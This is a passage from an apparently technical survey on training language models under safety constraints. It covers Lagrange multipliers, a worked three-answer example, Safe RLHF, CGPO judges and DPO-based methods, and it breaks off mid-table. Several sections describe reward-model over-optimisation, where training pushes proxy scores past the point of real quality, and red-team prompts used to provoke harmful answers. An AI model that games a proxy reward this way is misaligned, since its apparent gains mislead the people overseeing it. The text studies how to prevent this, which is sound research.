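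The other requirement is *strict feasibility*, or Slater's condition, which means that some model must have an expected cost strictly below the limit. For a chatbot, a model that refuses everything usually satisfies this condition. Latham and Moharrami also give a check that uses estimated scores. It takes the policy that always picks the answer with the best estimated score on the constrained quality, and subtracts an allowance for estimation error from that policy's average score. If the result is still above the threshold, the condition holds at the chosen confidence level.

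This reasoning assumes that we can choose any distribution over answers. A network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some of them, and averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. The curve may therefore have dents, and the lowest bound may stay above anything the network can achieve. This gap may well be small for a large network, which can approximate a wide range of distributions, but the basic theorem doesn't guarantee that. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) closes the gap for a relaxed fine-tuning problem by using an *augmented* Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on violations.

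### The best model for a given λ

Hold λ fixed. The term λτ is then a constant, and the best model maximises E[*r* − λ*C*] minus the KL penalty. This is the RLHF objective with *r* − λ*C* in place of *r*, so the formula from which DPO starts also gives the solution here:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,[\,r(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)\,]/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)}\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Each extra point of cost divides an answer's odds by e^(λ/β).

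The same formula gives the value of *D*. Taking logarithms, β log(π_λ/π_ref) equals *r* − λ*C* − β log Z_λ(x). The average of the left-hand side is the KL penalty itself. Subtracting it from the average of *r* − λ*C* leaves only the average of β log Z_λ(x). And Z_λ(x), which makes the probabilities sum to 1, is an average over answers from the reference model. So

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]\right] + \lambda \tau$$

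Huang and colleagues derive this closed form, with safety scores instead of costs. It doesn't depend on the model being trained, so a developer can sample answers from the reference model once, score them, and find λ before training anything. They build two training algorithms on this step, MoCAN and PeCAN.

The search is easy because of the shape of *D*. Its slope at λ is

$$D'(\lambda) = \tau - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\,C(x,y)\,]$$

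so *D* falls as long as the model π_λ is over the limit, and rises once it is under. The second derivative is the variance of the cost among a prompt's answers, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance is never negative, so *D* has no false minima. At the lowest point the expected cost equals the limit. If the model already complies at λ = 0, the lowest point is at zero and the constraint changes nothing.

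With several secondary objectives, each has its own multiplier. The correct multipliers are unique unless some weighted combination of the scores depends only on the prompt. For example, they would not be unique if two of the scores came from copies of the same toxicity classifier, because only the sum of those two multipliers would matter.

Huang and colleagues tried the search on 1,000 prompts with 128 answers each from a 7-billion-parameter model, and plain gradient descent converged within a few dozen steps. For reasonably strict margins, the estimate of λ stabilised once they used around 600 prompts. The number of answers per prompt mattered more. With fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, the estimate was too high, especially for strict margins, probably because a strict margin depends on answers that the reference model seldom writes, and a small sample contains few of them. An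 overestimate makes the trained model safer than the developer asked for and somewhat less helpful.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is detailed and harmful, B is a safe partial answer, and C is a refusal. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, their costs are 1, 0 and 0, and β is 1. Because only A has a nonzero cost, the expected cost is the probability of A.

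With no constraint, multiply each reference probability by the exponential of the reward:

$$0.5\,e^{2} \approx 3.69, \qquad 0.25\,e^{1} \approx 0.68, \qquad 0.25\,e^{0} = 0.25$$

Dividing by the total of 4.62 gives A a probability of 0.80, B 0.15 and C 0.05. Preference training has made the harmful answer much more common than in the reference model.

We now limit the expected cost to 0.20. The multiplier changes only A's term, which becomes 3.69e^(−λ). For A to have a probability of 0.20, its term must be a quarter of the other two combined, which is 0.93/4, or about 0.232. So e^λ must be 3.69/0.232, or about 15.9, and λ is about 2.77. The table compares this value with λ = 0 and with two guesses.

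| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected reward | *D*(λ) at a limit of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.74 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 1.48 | 1.03 |
| 2.77 | 0.200 | 0.585 | 0.215 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

Guessing a multiplier of 1 leaves the harmful answer at almost three times the limit. Guessing 5 meets the limit with room to spare but lowers the reward by 0.22 points more than necessary. The dual function is lowest at 2.77, as it should be. The constrained model's expected reward minus its KL divergence is 0.985 − 0.282 = 0.703, which equals *D*(2.77) and confirms strong duality.

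B and C share the probability taken from A in their existing ratio, about 2.7 to 1, because they have the same cost. The refusal therefore becomes four times as common as in the unconstrained model, even though the limit does not specifically restrict refusals. With a smaller β, a larger share of the probability taken from A would go to B.

### λ as a price

The right λ also gives the rate at which the best achievable objective falls as the developer tightens the limit. Lowering the limit from 0.20 to 0.19 reduces the best achievable objective from 0.703 to 0.675. That is a loss of 0.028 for a change of 0.01, or 2.8 per unit change in the limit, which is close to the λ of 2.77. This rate applies to the whole objective, including the KL penalty, so it differs from the rate at which reward alone falls.

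The multiplier λ rises as the limit gets stricter. In the example it is 1.38 at a limit of 0.50, 2.77 at 0.20 and 5.98 at 0.01. At a limit of exactly zero, the best compliant model drops A and gives B 0.73 and C 0.27. No finite λ produces this model, because the exponential weight on A never reaches zero. Strict feasibility fails at this limit, since no model can have an expected cost below zero.

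Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed λ for eight safety margins, from −1.4 (the trained model may be slightly less safe than the reference) to 5.4. Raising the margin from 0.1 to 1.2 increased λ from 0.35 to 0.5, while the smaller step from 4.5 to 5.4 increased it from 1.25 to 2.0. A developer who sees such a jump before training can decide whether the extra safety is worth the loss in helpfulness.

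Strict feasibility also limits how far a developer has to search for λ. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) includes an upper bound on λ that requires only one model known to be under the limit. In the example, a model that always answers B has a cost of 0, which is 0.20 below the limit. Its objective is 1 − log 4, or −0.39. Since *D*(0) is 1.53, the right λ cannot exceed (1.53 + 0.39)/0.20, or about 9.6. The bound is loose, and it gets looser as the gap between the model's cost and the limit shrinks.

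### Is a constraint only a weighted sum?

With a KL penalty, constraints and fixed weighted sums can produce exactly the same models. The model π_λ is what a developer would get by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward, with λ fixed in advance. Conversely, any fixed weight gives the best model for some cost limit, namely the expected cost of the model it produces.

The objection is correct about the models, but the developer can't tell from the limit of 0.20 that the weight should be 2.77. Calculating that weight took every reward, every cost, the reference probabilities and β, and the weight changes when any of these do. Suppose the developer starts again from a safer reference model, which gives the three answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The same limit then needs a λ of only 1.38. Keeping the old weight would make the model safer than the limit requires, lowering the probability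 of A to 0.06 and the expected reward from 0.98 to 0.81.

The mix of prompts also matters. If half of the developer's prompts are like the one in the example and no answer to the other half has any cost, an average cost of 0.20 allows the harmful answer 40% of the time on the risky half, and λ drops to 1.79. Some developers would consider this a loophole. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee applies to the average over a fixed distribution of prompts, not to any single prompt or answer. Limits on individual prompts or on the worst cases need a different formulation.

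### Without the KL penalty

The equivalence between constraints and weighted sums depends on the KL penalty. Without the penalty and answer C, but with the same limit of 0.20, the best policy in the example gives A 20% of the time and B 80%, for an expected reward of 1.2. Under a weighted sum, A scores 2 − λ and B scores 1. If λ is below 1, the best policy always gives A, which breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, it always gives B, for a reward of only 1. At λ = 1 the two answers tie, and so does every mixture of them, so no weight singles out the 20–80 mixture.

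Strong duality still holds, since the lowest value of the dual function is 1.2, at λ = 1. But a developer who knows the right weight and the right value can still end up with the wrong model. In a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the reinforcement-learning theorist Csaba Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right weight is enough. He compares the constrained problem to rock-paper-scissors, with λ as the opponent. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy breaks even on average, but only random play still does once the opponent adapts.

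Szepesvári argues against Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of one scalar reward. He concludes that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, prove a related result, that no reward which assigns a fixed number to each state and action can express every problem in a wider class that includes constrained ones. Bowling, Martin and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the precise conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

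For language models the difficulty is smaller than it sounds. Preference learning nearly always includes a KL penalty, which makes the optimum unique, as Latham and Moharrami note. Even without the penalty, the effect would be slight. Szepesvári cites a theorem from Eitan Altman's textbook on constrained processes, which states that a problem with *n* constraints always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most *n* states. If each prompt is a state and each whole answer an action, then with one constraint and a million prompts, an optimal policy needs to randomise its answer to at most one prompt.

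The problem partly returns when the penalty is weak. If A and B keep their original proportion of two to one and β is 0.01, a multiplier λ of 1.02 holds A at 20%, but 1.00 gives 67% and 1.05 gives 1%. As β gets smaller, the developer has to know λ more precisely, so a guessed weight becomes less useful.

The limit applies to a model that samples its answers, and a product that always returns the most likely answer can break it. If the limit in the three-answer example were 0.45, the best model would give A 45% of the time, B 40% and C 15%. The product would then return A, the harmful answer, every time. Szepesvári mentions that organisations may want deterministic policies because randomness is hard to explain to customers and regulators. In a constrained problem, however, the best deterministic policy may be much worse than the best random one. Even checking whether a compliant deterministic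 policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases.

### The same formula in controlled generation

Research on controlled text generation, which tries to give a model's output chosen properties, arrived at the same exponential formula without any preference data. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, start from a pretrained model *a* and a list of features φ₁, φ₂ and so on that can be measured in any text. The developer states what the average of each feature should be. A target of 1 for "is about sports" requires every text to be about sports. A target of 0.5 for "mentions a woman" constrains the collection as a whole, and no single text can meet or break it. The task is to find the distribution *p* that meets all the targets with the smallest KL divergence from *a*. The solution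 is

$$p(y) \ \propto\ a(y)\ \exp\!\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\, \phi_i(y)\Big)$$

or a limit of distributions of this form when some target has to hold for every text. This is the constrained formula with the reward removed. Since the targets are exact values and not upper limits, the multipliers can have either sign.

In the three-answer example, meeting the limit of 0.20 with the smallest possible change to the reference model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B and C 0.4 each, because without the reward nothing favours the partial answer over the refusal. The expected reward is 0.80. Including the reward in the objective raises it to 0.98 at the same expected cost.

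Khalifa and colleagues find the multipliers much as Huang and colleagues do. They sample texts from the original model, give each one a weight of exp(Σλᵢφᵢ), and adjust the multipliers until the weighted average of each φᵢ matches its target. They then train a network to imitate *p* using sampled texts, weighting each text by how much more probable it is under *p* than under the model that produced it. Whenever the network gets closer to *p* than the sampling model is, the network replaces it.

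Their main test was of gender balance, using a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, and the target was 50%. For a single yes-or-no feature, the multiplier λ can be calculated by hand. Each biography of a woman has to become about 12.5 times as likely relative to each biography of a man, so λ is ln 12.5, or about 2.5. After training, about 36% of the biographies were about women (the paper's text gives 35.6% and its table 36.7%).

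This is a large improvement but well short of 50%. Training also missed its targets when the researchers set them for four professions at once. Artists rose from about 10% of biographies to 31.6% and scientists from 1.5% to about 20%, against a target of 40% for each. Business and sports, which the researchers wanted to reduce to 10%, came much closer, at 10.2% and 11.9%. Training was better at suppressing common kinds of text than at producing rare ones. When the researchers required every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women, 74.7% were about scientists and 28.8% were about women.

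The formula for *p* meets its targets to any accuracy the developer wants, so the shortfall must come from the second stage. A further experiment supports this. The researchers sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned the model on most of them by ordinary imitation. Although every training example contained the word, only 56% of the model's texts did at the point where it fitted unseen examples best. Further training raised that share only by overfitting.

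Khalifa and colleagues also compared their method with reinforcement learning on the feature score minus a KL penalty with a fixed weight, the approach that RLHF inherited. Over 17 constraints that every text had to meet, reinforcement learning satisfied them slightly more often, but its output was less varied and its training less stable. In one run, which rewarded very positive text, a single sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism made up 4,418 of 10,000 samples. Training had missed the objective's exact optimum, which makes every qualifying text more likely by the same factor and so preserves their relative frequencies.

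## Training under a constraint with reinforcement learning

Knowing the formula for the best constrained model doesn't guarantee that a trained network will follow it, as the shortfall in the biography experiment showed. Reinforcement learning trains the network on answers it has just written, and it can adjust λ in the same loop. After each change to the model, the trainer measures the average cost again, then raises λ if the average is over the limit and lowers it if the average is under. *Safe RLHF* describes itself as probably the first work to bring this loop from constrained reinforcement learning to RLHF, and its appendix sets out each step.

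### One training step

The model writes two answers to each prompt in a batch. The reward model and the cost model each score the finished answers. The trainer then applies the KL penalty token by token, subtracting half of it from the reward and adding the other half to the cost.

For each token, the trainer estimates whether the answer went on to score higher or lower than expected at that point. This gives two advantages, $A_r$ for reward and $A_c$ for cost, which combine into one:

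$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1+\lambda}$$

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. It also removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than about 10% in one update. Dividing by 1 + λ stops a large multiplier from producing huge updates, but it shrinks the reward while leaving the KL penalty unchanged. Relative to the reward, the penalty has strength (1 + λ)β/2, which equals β when λ is 1 and grows with λ. A strict limit therefore also keeps the model closer to the reference model, which the standard constrained problem does not require.

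Last comes the multiplier. With $\bar C$ as a moving average of the cost, τ as the limit and α as a step size, the update is

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\, \lambda\, (\bar C - \tau)$$

The researchers wanted every answer to have a cost below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. After the first round of training, they lowered the limit from 0 to −3 to leave a margin.

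Here are three updates with the settings of their third round, in which τ is −3, α is 0.04 and λ starts at 1. The average costs are invented. The last column follows one kind of answer that is both more helpful ($A_r$ = 2) and more harmful ($A_c$ = 1.6) than expected.

| Update | Average cost | Amount over the limit | New λ | Combined advantage of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1.00 | 0.20 |
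| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.22 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.35 | −0.07 |
| 3 | −5 | −2 | 1.21 | 0.03 |

At first, training makes this answer more likely. After the second update it makes the answer less likely, and after the third it makes it slightly more likely again. The multiplier still rises at the second update because the average cost of −1, although already negative, is above the limit of −3.

Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive but makes the step size depend on λ. An average cost 5 points over the limit multiplies λ by 1.02 when λ is 0.1, by 1.22 when λ is 1, and by 2.7 when λ is 5. A multiplier that has shrunk during a long period of compliance therefore reacts slowly to new violations, and a large one can easily overshoot.

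### What Safe RLHF achieved

The researchers put Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model with 7 billion parameters, through three rounds of this training. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Helpfulness also improved, as the Elo gains described earlier show. These 2023 results come from a model that is weak by present standards, but they showed that the loop could work on a language model.

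Other parts of the training contributed to this result alongside the multiplier. From the second round, the researchers attacked their own model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers (*red-teaming*) and added the successful kinds of attack to the training prompts. In every round, crowdworkers labelled new answers, and the team trained a new reward model and a new cost model on them. The evaluation set included a tenth of the red-team prompts from each phase, so the later models had trained on attacks very similar to some of those in the test. Each round also used the previous round's model as its reference, so the KL penalty measured only the change within that round and not the total distance from Alpaca.

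*Safe RLHF* also compared its adjusted multiplier, λ, with a fixed weight on the cost, ν. It trained models with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and used GPT-4 to compare their answers with Alpaca's. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but smaller improvements than the adjusted multiplier. During the first round of *Safe RLHF*, λ fell once the average cost met the limit, which gave the reward more weight in each update.

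This result is somewhat surprising, since in theory, for any constraint, some fixed weight gives the same model. The seven weights tested may have missed the right value. If the fixed-weight runs used the ordinary KL penalty, that penalty was also very weak relative to the scores at the largest weights. This can't explain the result at ν = 1, though, where the two penalties are equally strong. The experiment shows that a multiplier can find a good trade-off in one run, but it is weaker evidence that no fixed weight could have matched it.

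In a further test, crowdworkers compared answers from the first round, this time giving a single overall judgement for each comparison. Training with ordinary PPO on these judgements made the model clearly more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than *Safe RLHF* did.

### Stopping at the proxy point

*Safe RLHF* limits harm but lets the reward rise indefinitely, so it remains open to over-optimisation. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, limit the rewards themselves. They define a reward's *proxy point* as the value beyond which raising it lowers true quality. Training should raise each reward to its proxy point and hold it there.

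They tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model reads part of a conversation and writes the next line. One score, METEOR, measures how closely the words and phrasing match the line the person actually said. The other comes from a classifier that checks whether the two lines have the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other automatic metrics, covering the quality and variety of the wording, as a stand-in for true quality.

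To locate the proxy points, the researchers trained models on each of the two scores separately, with no KL penalty. Each time, true quality rose with the score, peaked and then fell. Because the scores are correlated, training on one also moves the other, so the researchers fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores and took its highest point. This point differed from the two separate peaks and, although it was only a prediction, made a better target in later training.

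There are several ways to turn these points into a training problem, and the researchers compared six:

| Method | What training aims for | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without KL | Highest weighted sum of the scores | None |
| PPO | Highest weighted sum of the scores | KL divergence below a limit |
| PPO-SAT | Scores that match their proxy points | None |
| μ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence from the reference model | Each score at or above its proxy point |
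| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum of the scores | Each score at or below its proxy point, and KL divergence below a limit |
| ξ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence from the reference model | Each score equal to its proxy point |

ξ-PPO solves the same problem that Khalifa and colleagues posed for controlled generation. Its multipliers can be negative, so if a score overshoots its target, training pushes it back down.

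Noisy measurements made the multipliers unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues made some practical fixes. They passed each multiplier through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1 for equality constraints. With a single inequality constraint, this is equivalent to dividing by 1 + λ, as *Safe RLHF* does, because λ/(1 + λ) is the sigmoid of ln λ. They also used little momentum, which carries earlier updates forward, because more of it kept a multiplier high long after the model had met its constraint. They measured violations from the rewards the model received rather than from its predictions of those rewards, which were unreliable early in training.

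μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest quality, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The comparison was reasonably fair, because plain PPO and PPO-SAT got the best weights from ten trial runs, as many as the team had used to find the proxy points. μ-PPO let the intent score drift above its proxy point, which may explain why it finished behind ξ-PPO. All-PPO kept both scores under their limits but did worse, apparently because its training was less stable. When the researchers trained for three times as long as planned, ξ-PPO also held its quality better than PPO, whose weights they had tuned for the shorter run.

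A developer who misjudges the proxy points by 10% in either direction loses some of the benefit. With thresholds 10% lower, quality rose faster at first because the model soon met the easier targets and could move back towards the reference model. But it levelled off at a lower value. With thresholds 10% higher, training pushed the scores past the point where they were useful, and quality suffered.

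Finding the points took ten runs, so the team also tried to find them in a single run. Their method trains with ξ-PPO until the scores reach a set of candidate thresholds, measures true quality, and uses the Nelder-Mead algorithm to choose the next candidates. Nelder-Mead compares a few candidates and moves away from the worst, without needing gradients. The run lasted 256,000 steps, twice the usual length, while ten full-length runs plus a final one would take about 1.4 million. The search reached good quality, though one run settled on a local peak when a higher one existed. The range of achievable thresholds was also small, so the starting candidates may already have included a fairly good pair.

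These results come from one small model and two scores, with automatic metrics in place of human judgement. Every version also needs some access to the true objective to find the proxy points. For a chatbot, that means paying people to rate answers at intervals during training. The developer would then need fresh ratings for the final evaluation, because reusing the earlier ones would test the model on the same data used to set the thresholds.

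### Judges in place of a multiplier

Some requirements cannot usefully be met in part. The answer to a maths problem is right or wrong, and a harmless question should get a reply. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) describes Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which researchers at Meta developed for such cases. CGPO maximises the reward while requiring every answer to satisfy every constraint, with a separate limit on the KL divergence. A multiplier suits this requirement badly, because no finite λ enforces a limit of exactly zero violations.

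CGPO instead uses a *mixture of judges*. Some are simple programs that can, for example, check a numerical answer, and others are language models that check for faults such as an unnecessary refusal. At each step the model writes several answers to a prompt. Answers that pass every judge go into the positive group, and the rest go into the negative group. One version of the update makes high-reward answers in the positive group more likely and low-reward answers in the negative group less likely. Another version trains only on the high-reward answers in the positive group. Suppose a wrong solution to a maths problem has a reward of 4 and a correct one has a reward of 3. PPO on the reward alone would favour the wrong solution. In CGPO only the correct one can become more likely, however large the difference in reward.

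The method also uses a separate reward model, judges and training settings for each type of prompt, because a mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit ordinary questions but still produce risky answers to dangerous ones.

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 70B on five tasks, including chat, coding and safety. They report that CGPO improved on PPO by 7.4% on AlpacaEval-2 (general chat), 12.5% on Arena-Hard (harder questions), 5% on HumanEval (coding), and 2% on tests of mathematics and instruction following. PPO's coding scores fell sharply after a certain number of training steps, while CGPO's kept rising. This is good evidence that judges can prevent a severe form of over-optimisation in a model much larger than GPT-2 or Alpaca-7B.

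The comparison doesn't show how much the constrained update contributed, though, because the judges gave CGPO information that PPO's reward model lacked, including whether a solution was correct, and CGPO also had settings chosen for each task. The method also doesn't let a developer specify an average cost of −3 or a violation rate of 2%. An answer that fails a judge's check is treated the same whether its fault is slight or serious, so a multiplier remains the more natural tool for graded properties.

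### Why the multiplier oscillates

The multiplier λ responds to violations after they occur. It keeps rising while the average cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes down to the limit, and it then pushes the cost well below. λ falls while the cost is under the limit, so it is too low to hold the cost there when the cost climbs back. On a training plot, the cost swings above and below its limit, and λ follows about a quarter of a cycle behind. Using a moving average of the cost adds further delay.

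*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a simple problem. One player chooses *x* to maximise the product *xy*, and the other chooses *y* to minimise it. The solution is *x* = *y* = 0. If each player takes a gradient step of size α, the new values are *x* + α*y* and *y* − α*x*. The pair circles the solution, and the distance to the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) at every step. With α = 0.1, that distance is 64% larger after 100 steps. Smaller steps slow this growth but do not reverse it.

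In RLHF the KL penalty counteracts this by pulling the model towards a single best distribution for each λ, but the pull isn't always strong enough. In a second example from Li and colleagues, a model chooses between two answers and may give the more rewarding one at most 30% of the time, with β set to 0.05. The reference model already gives that answer 30% of the time, so the correct solution is to leave the model unchanged, with λ at 1. With step sizes of 0.6, the standard updates don't converge to that solution.

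The step size α causes much of the oscillation. Near the solution, each joint update of the model and λ multiplies the squared distance to the solution by roughly 1 − 0.05α + 0.21α², where 0.21 is the variance of a 30% event. This factor is 1.05 at α = 0.6, so the oscillation grows, but the factor drops below 1 once α is under about 0.24. A developer who sees λ oscillating should therefore try smaller steps before changing the algorithm. Smaller steps slow training, however, and nobody knows the safe step size for a large network in advance.

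For standard updates, the general theory guarantees only that the average model over training approaches the solution, and even this result assumes that training can choose any distribution over answers. The average model picks a saved checkpoint at random for each prompt, so it can meet the limit even if half of the checkpoints break it. Developers normally release a single checkpoint, often the last, which this guarantee does not cover. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this weakness. With any algorithm, it makes sense to check several late checkpoints against the limit and release one that meets it.

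### Optimistic updates

An *optimistic* update reduces the delay by using a prediction of the next violation. It replaces the latest violation $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, which is what the next violation would be if the most recent change repeated. In the three-update example, the average cost fell from 5 points over the limit to 2 points over. The ordinary rule raised λ again because the violation was still positive. The optimistic rule would have used 2 × 2 − 5 = −1 and lowered λ while the cost was still above the limit.

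Li and colleagues prove that when both the model and λ use such predictions, the last model in training converges to the solution, and the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor per step. The proof for unrestricted distributions assumes strict feasibility, bounded scores and a reference model that gives every answer some probability. Under further assumptions, a network with limited parameters ends training within some distance of the best model it can represent. That distance depends on the errors in each update, which may be large in practice.

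The researchers also tested the method on a language model, Alpaca-7B, with the published reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the standard version ended training with worse safety. But they deliberately chose large steps to make the standard method unstable, with a learning rate about 5 times that of *Safe RLHF* and a step size for λ at least 12 times as large. The experiment supports using optimistic updates to protect against badly chosen steps, but it doesn't show whether they help when the steps are sensible. The model update was ordinary PPO, with the prediction applied only to λ, so the proof doesn't cover the run directly. The researchers used the same reward and cost models for training and for the final scores.

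### Training without score models

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address a different source of error, the learned reward and cost models. Their two algorithms ask people directly at every training step. If 73% of evaluators prefer one conversation to another, inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score difference of about 1, which training can use immediately. To adjust λ, the algorithms ask evaluators to judge single conversations as harmless or harmful, and an even split means that a conversation is exactly at the limit.

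The work is almost entirely theoretical. For the first algorithm, the average shortfall in reward and the average violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of training steps, with extra error terms for having few evaluators and for cutting conversations short. For the second algorithm, the rate is 1/*T*^(1/4). Ignoring constants, reducing an error to 0.01 takes 10,000 steps with the first algorithm and 100 million with the second. These are again averages over training, so the results do not rule out oscillation.

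The only experiment used simulated evaluators on an artificial problem with 10 states and 4 actions. Both algorithms reduced the violation and the shortfall in reward, but the second did so much more slowly. The first needs comparisons for every combination of state and action. With 64 evaluators and one sampled pair for each of the 40 combinations, it needs 5,120 judgements per step. A language model has far too many possible texts for this method. The second algorithm avoids these comparisons by comparing the current model with a randomly altered copy, but its error bound still grows with the number of combinations. Liu and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

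### A fixed penalty above the limit

It is also possible to stop adjusting λ altogether. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, choose a penalty in advance and apply it only to the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[\,C(x,y)\,] - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

They add the usual KL penalty in training. Unlike fixed weighting, this method gives the model no benefit for reducing the cost further once it meets the limit. In the earlier example with three answers and a limit of 0.20, an ordinary weight of 5 cut the probability of the harmful answer to 3%. With the new penalty, a weight of 5 gives exactly 20%, as does any other value above the right multiplier, 2.77. A developer can therefore guess high without making the best model too cautious. A guess that is too low still misses the limit, since a weight of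 1 leaves the harmful answer at 59% under either method.

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem that the best model for the penalised objective exceeds the cost limit by at most ε if no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size and λ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. The reasoning is that breaking the limit can improve the objective only if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. But if rewards can be negative, as the theorem allows, the extra reward can reach $2R_{\max}$, so the violation can reach 2ε. With rewards between −10 and 10, λ would have to be at least 2,000 to guarantee a violation of no more than 0.01.

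Pandit and colleagues instead chose a moderate λ by experiment, without reference to $R_{\max}$, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the models they trained. Their λ may well be large enough anyway, because any value above the right multiplier is. The theorem also applies only to the optimum, which training may not reach, and only to the average cost, as the researchers acknowledge. The penalty doesn't ensure smooth training either. It acts at full strength just above the limit and not at all just below it, so the average cost can still jump back and forth across the limit.

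Human evaluators compared language models trained with this method and with *Safe RLHF* on 1,172 prompts, some of them designed to get round safety training. The method won 59% of comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, with ties counted as half. On 120 unseen adversarial prompts, 106 of its answers were classified as safe, against 22 for *Safe RLHF*, but these classifications came from the method's own cost model.

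The better human ratings could come from either the penalty or the new cost model, since both changed together. Separating their effects would take a run of the original multiplier loop with the new cost model. This model is a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled answers, which the team introduced because the original cost model often marked harmless answers as unsafe when they contained words such as "dangerous". Their examples of this are convincing, but their theoretical objection is less so. They argue that comparisons outnumber safety labels as the number of answers grows, because five answers give ten pairs but only five labels. However, the loss in *Safe RLHF* counts both answers' labels in every pair, so those ten pairs come with twenty label terms.

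## Training under a constraint without reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can adjust λ during training because the model keeps writing new answers, but generating and scoring those answers is expensive, and the loop can be unstable. The closed-form solution suggests a cheaper approach. For a fixed λ, the best constrained model is the ordinary RLHF optimum for the combined score

$$s_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)$$

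and DPO can train towards an RLHF optimum using labelled pairs alone. A developer then needs two things: pairs whose labels follow this score, and the right value of λ.

### Labels for a combined score

People label helpfulness and harm separately, so no dataset comes with preferences that follow *s*_λ. A developer who has a reward model and a cost model can generate them. Both models score each answer in a pair, and answer A is labelled the winner with probability σ(*s*_λ(A) − *s*_λ(B)). Suppose A has 2 points more reward than B and 3 points more cost. At λ = 0.5, A's combined score is 0.5 higher than B's, and A is labelled the winner 62% of the time. At λ = 1, its score is 1 point lower, and the figure falls to 27%. The developer then trains the language model on these labels with the standard DPO loss.

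The draw is random because a rule that always picked the higher score would give a lead of 0.5 and a lead of 5 the same label. Even with random draws, a dataset with one label per pair can hardly distinguish between large leads, because the lower-scoring answer wins about once in 150 draws when it trails by 5 points and once in 22,000 when it trails by 10. A developer who has already calculated the probability could avoid the draw by including both orders in the loss and weighting each by its probability. This loss has the same expected value as the sampled one, without the sampling noise.

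### Estimating λ before training

MoCAN, the first of Huang and colleagues' two algorithms, finds λ from stored answers and then trains the model once. It uses safety scores, which are costs with the sign reversed, and requires the trained model to score above the reference model by a set margin.

1. Sample answers from the reference model and store their reward and safety scores.
2. Average the safety scores and add the margin, which gives the level that the trained model must reach.
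3. Search for λ. For each trial value, weight the stored answers to a prompt in proportion to exp(*s*_λ/β), so that they stand in for answers from π_λ, and compare their weighted average safety with the required level.
4. Label pairs of answers with the combined score at the chosen λ, and train with DPO.

A developer can reuse the stored scores for other margins or values of β.

The search over 1,000 prompts described earlier used answers from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, scored by the published reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. The search produced eight multipliers. The researchers then trained a model at each one, using about 27,000 pairs with β set to 0.1, and compared the safety gains with the predictions.

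| λ | Predicted safety gain | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
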